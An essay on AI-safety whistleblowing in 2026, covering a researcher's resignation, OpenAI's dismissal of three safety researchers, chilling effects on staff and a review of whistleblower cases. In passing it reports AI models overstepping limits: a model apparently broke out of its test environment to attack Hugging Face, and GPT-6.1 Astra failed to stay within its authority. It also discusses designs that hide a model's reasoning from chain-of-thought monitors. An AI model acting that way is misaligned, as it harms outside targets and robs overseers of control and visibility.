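
Signature counts don't reliably show what people privately think. In November 2023, 95% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman, and at least some may have signed because nearly everyone else had. The July letter could understate support, since people who agreed with it may have been afraid to sign.

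In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly. He warned that some researchers saw a meaningful chance that the AI they were building would cause human extinction. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had alarmed him days earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal account. After his resignation, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both endorsed the idea of pacing.

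Anthropic's leaders did not conceal the view that Coxon expressed. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, notes that Amodei himself puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%. They disagreed about what a person who believes this should do, and Coxon decided that he should leave.

Coxon's colleagues may have held many views. "Some researchers" could mean a handful or most of them, and "a meaningful chance" could mean 2% or 40%, the same weakness that Sherman Kent found in the phrase "serious possibility". It would help if Anthropic polled its researchers anonymously for their probabilities and published the whole range. It is also unclear from Coxon's resignation whether he had first raised his worry inside the company, or what answer he got.

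Wiblin argues that public objections by staff have achieved a lot for the effort involved, partly because companies fear losing people they need and partly because many people inside want to do the right thing. If so, a company has less to fear from one resignation than from others following it. The evidence is mainly that Amodei and Altman endorsed pacing after Coxon resigned. Their endorsements also followed the July letter and a summer of security incidents, so no one can say how much his resignation contributed.

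### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety or alignment. They had been worried about a change in how AI models reason. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer, and researchers read it to catch misbehaviour. A newer kind of design could let a model reason for longer while writing less of it down, which might make the model more capable but harder to monitor.

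According to Hindustan Times, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says that after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, he shared a version with him that left out company secrets.

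Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and he had argued internally that METR might not get enough access. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the records. Korbak talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the article "confused", though he too worried about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI dismissed the three in separate meetings, all at 2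 p.m.

### What each side says about the dismissals

Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces in full OpenAI's main statement, given on October 9. In it, OpenAI's research leaders said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and a breach of trust that went beyond anything in the researchers' letter. They added, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once, and that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

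The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons, none in writing. The table draws on their posts, their letter and their statements to reporters.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and he kept his managers informed |
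| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting and asked IT to remove it; she opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

All three deny giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. They and Greenblatt also deny being the source for The Information's article. Korbak believes that OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was becoming harder to monitor what AI agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni was less certain by late October. He told followers on X that part of him wished it was only a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

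OpenAI has partly answered two of the researchers' points. Its spokeswoman said that staff did not have approval to use Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself in Wang's case, which does not explain what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

Setting messages to delete automatically is weak evidence that an employee leaked. Suppose an investigator starts with a 10% suspicion of one researcher, 90% of leakers would use the setting, and 60% of innocent safety researchers use it because they consider it good security. Learning that the researcher uses it should raise the investigator's suspicion only to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54), or about 14%. A company can also object to the setting because it prevents an investigator from checking what an employee told an outsider about secret work, even if the employee said nothing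 improper.

Wiblin considers the reasons weak and probably a pretext, because they differed from person to person even though OpenAI dismissed all three at the same time. However, one investigation can uncover different conduct by different people, and an employer may hold simultaneous meetings so that nobody can warn the others. Still, if the conduct was as serious as OpenAI says, it is hard to see why the company could not have told each person privately what they had done.

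The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who had done the same things. The researchers' account would become more likely if OpenAI kept those who had never criticised it, and OpenAI's account would become more likely if it dismissed people for this conduct whatever their opinions. Investigators also interviewed other employees, but outsiders don't know who they were, whether they had used auto-deleting messages, or whether they kept their jobs.

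On October 13, after the dismissals, the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recording device in a room where executives met, UA.News reports. The case has no known connection to the three researchers and came too late to explain the decision, but it makes a company's fear of leaks easier to understand.

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, after an internal investigation into alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said that OpenAI had reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about poor security, and that the document it accused him of leaking contained nothing sensitive. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure. In February 2026 the advocacy group Demand Progress,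 citing The Wall Street Journal, wrote in *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* that OpenAI had fired a safety executive after she warned about a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The timing does not establish that OpenAI fired her because of the warning, and the group was campaigning for stricter laws. Several similar disputes at one company could point to a pattern of retaliation, but they could also arise because safety staff handle unusually sensitive information and talk to outsiders more than their colleagues do.

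When the first reports appeared on October 1, before OpenAI had named anyone, Casar, a House Democrat, said "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. On October 29 he and 19 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions. Constantin reports that they asked what the three people it had dismissed had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns or spoke to safety groups, and requested a promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of November 13, and no public reply is known.

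### The chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid doing something permitted because they fear punishment for it. Korbak and colleagues say the dismissals had this effect on their former coworkers. In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, they wrote that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone has to guess "where the line is". In 2024, Kokotajlo had already said that OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence faced a chilling effect, while communications and lobbying staff gained influence over what was fit to publish (Fortune, 2024).

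Uncertainty about a rule can silence people more than the rule itself does. Suppose an engineer values telling an outside evaluator about a doubt at 6 and keeping her job at 100. If a written rule permits the conversation, she might put the chance of dismissal at 1%, so her expected loss is 1 and she speaks. If she can't tell what the rule is and puts the chance at 10%, her expected loss is 10 and she keeps quiet. OpenAI could lower her estimate by clarifying its rules, without letting her share anything more than before.

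OpenAI describes its policies on sensitive information as clear, while the researchers say that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time". Both could be right if the general rule was clear but nobody had worked out how it applied to an employee whose job was to tell an investigator what had happened.

There is little evidence that other staff have gone quiet. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues now say they are afraid of talking to third parties and of raising safety concerns. His account is second-hand, and people who stay in touch with him may be more worried than the rest. OpenAI replies that spirited and highly critical debates on safety happen there every day. But staff could still debate freely inside the company while becoming more careful with outsiders. OpenAI could check for this by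 comparing how often its researchers contacted outside safety groups before and after October, or by repeating an anonymous survey if it had run one earlier.

The dismissals can also have a chilling effect whoever is right. Staff at OpenAI know little more than the public does about what the three did. A colleague who concludes that they lost their jobs for speaking up will act on that belief even if it is false, as in Morrison and Milliken's example of the dissenter who misses a promotion. OpenAI says it keeps individual employment matters private, which protects the people it dismissed from further accusations. But staff then have to rely more on rumour, and Wang says colleagues were hearing vague rumours that discredited her and the others.

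The two sides are closer on the remedy. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, keep its promise of embedded evaluators, and preserve the ability to monitor its models. A research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations in an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR. Wang's response was to wait and see.

OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors clarified what happens when an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches an assessor at Apollo Research. OpenAI must be told before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees now know what to expect, but they also know that their employer will learn of the approach. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Wang feared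 that employees would be too afraid to tell the auditors what was going on. Letting staff speak to an assessor about an agreed list of topics, without OpenAI learning their names, would address more of that fear but would make leaks harder to trace.

### A release that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its newest model, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that the concern was the model's failure to stay reliably within the limits of its authority during internal tests.

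The two employees who wrote to executives earlier in the year did not get this outcome. Nobody outside OpenAI knows who raised the doubts about GPT-6.1 Astra, whether they used a formal channel or an ordinary meeting, or whether anyone argued for releasing it. An evaluator may have had to argue for weeks, or the test results may have been so bad that nobody disagreed.

OpenAI's circumstances had also changed. By late September it had paused training of its most advanced models, and journalists and politicians were following every incident. The decision not to release the model may show that OpenAI had become more willing to listen to its staff, or that releasing a troublesome model had become riskier for the company. An evaluator wondering whether her next report will change anything would learn more from an account of how this doubt reached the decision-makers, even with names removed, than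 from the announcement that the release was called off.

### Patterns in the collected cases

AIWI reviewed more than 70 whistleblowing cases related to AI safety and published 22 of them. Six involve named people or groups, and 16 are anonymous. Three of the named cases are those of Gebru, Jones, and Kokotajlo with his fellow signatories. In the other three, Frances Haugen disclosed documents about harm from Facebook's products, Jack Poulson opposed a censored search engine that Google was building for China, and Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla.

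AIWI's announcement of the collection implies that all six tried internal channels first, but its findings page gives only a "majority", which matches the four of six in the individual case studies. Poulson, for example, spent about a month asking Google for an explanation before he resigned. On either count, most of the six don't fit the picture of a disloyal employee who goes straight to the press.

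AIWI reports that every named case led to some change at the company, but it may have found these cases because they had an effect. Someone who resigned over a safety problem and changed nothing would attract less coverage. AIWI also did not ask the companies whether they would have made the changes anyway.

Three of the six people started organisations that work on AI accountability, and Jones kept his job. Krupski won both of his legal cases and received about £10,000, but he can't find work. At least three of the six had legal help.

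Journalists made all 16 anonymous cases public between March 2025 and February 2026. That one-year total exceeds the number of named cases AIWI had documented over nearly a decade (AIWI). More people may now prefer anonymity, and AIWI may have searched recent news more thoroughly. Reporters were also paying more attention to AI companies. Six of the cases involve OpenAI and five involve xAI. These counts don't show that those two companies treat dissent worst, because they aren't adjusted for how many staff each company has or how many concerns staff raised.

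Several of the anonymous cases concern overstated claims as well as ignored warnings. In April 2025 insiders said that OpenAI had cut the time for safety evaluations of its main models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. If so, readers could have trusted the published results too much even if every number was correct. In another case, Meta allegedly submitted a specially tuned version of a model for benchmark tests instead of the public version.

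Anonymity does not always protect employees who talk to reporters. In February 2026 insiders reported that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, documents and email. The team used it to compare news articles with these records and work out which employees had seen the leaked information. A company has a legitimate reason to trace stolen secrets, but the same tool can identify someone who told a reporter about a skipped test.

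### Why the failures become public

In its announcement, AIWI describes five of the 16 anonymous cases. It reports that in each one, internal channels for the concern did not exist, were inadequate, or were themselves part of the complaint. Concerns that a company resolves rarely reach a journalist, so these cases do not show that internal channels almost always fail.

News reports can make two companies look almost equally bad even when one resolves far more of its staff's concerns. Suppose that staff at one company raise 1,000 concerns and the company resolves 900 of them. If 5% of the unresolved concerns and 0.1% of the resolved ones become public, the public will hear of about five unresolved concerns and one resolved concern. About 85% of public cases will then be unresolved, although the true rate is 10%. At a second company, where half of all concerns go unresolved, the same rates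 of publicity would make about 98% of public cases unresolved.

The number of public cases is more informative than the share, since the second company would have about 26 and the first about six. But this holds only if staff at both companies are equally likely to go public. If the second company frightens its staff so much that only 1% of unresolved concerns become public, it will also have about six public cases, and outsiders will find it hard to tell the two companies apart.

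Companies could make the public record more representative by publishing examples of concerns that changed a decision, as OpenAI partly did when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. They would naturally choose flattering examples, so a random sample checked by an outside body would be better evidence. Neither that sample nor any collection of public cases can include engineers who noticed a fault and told nobody.
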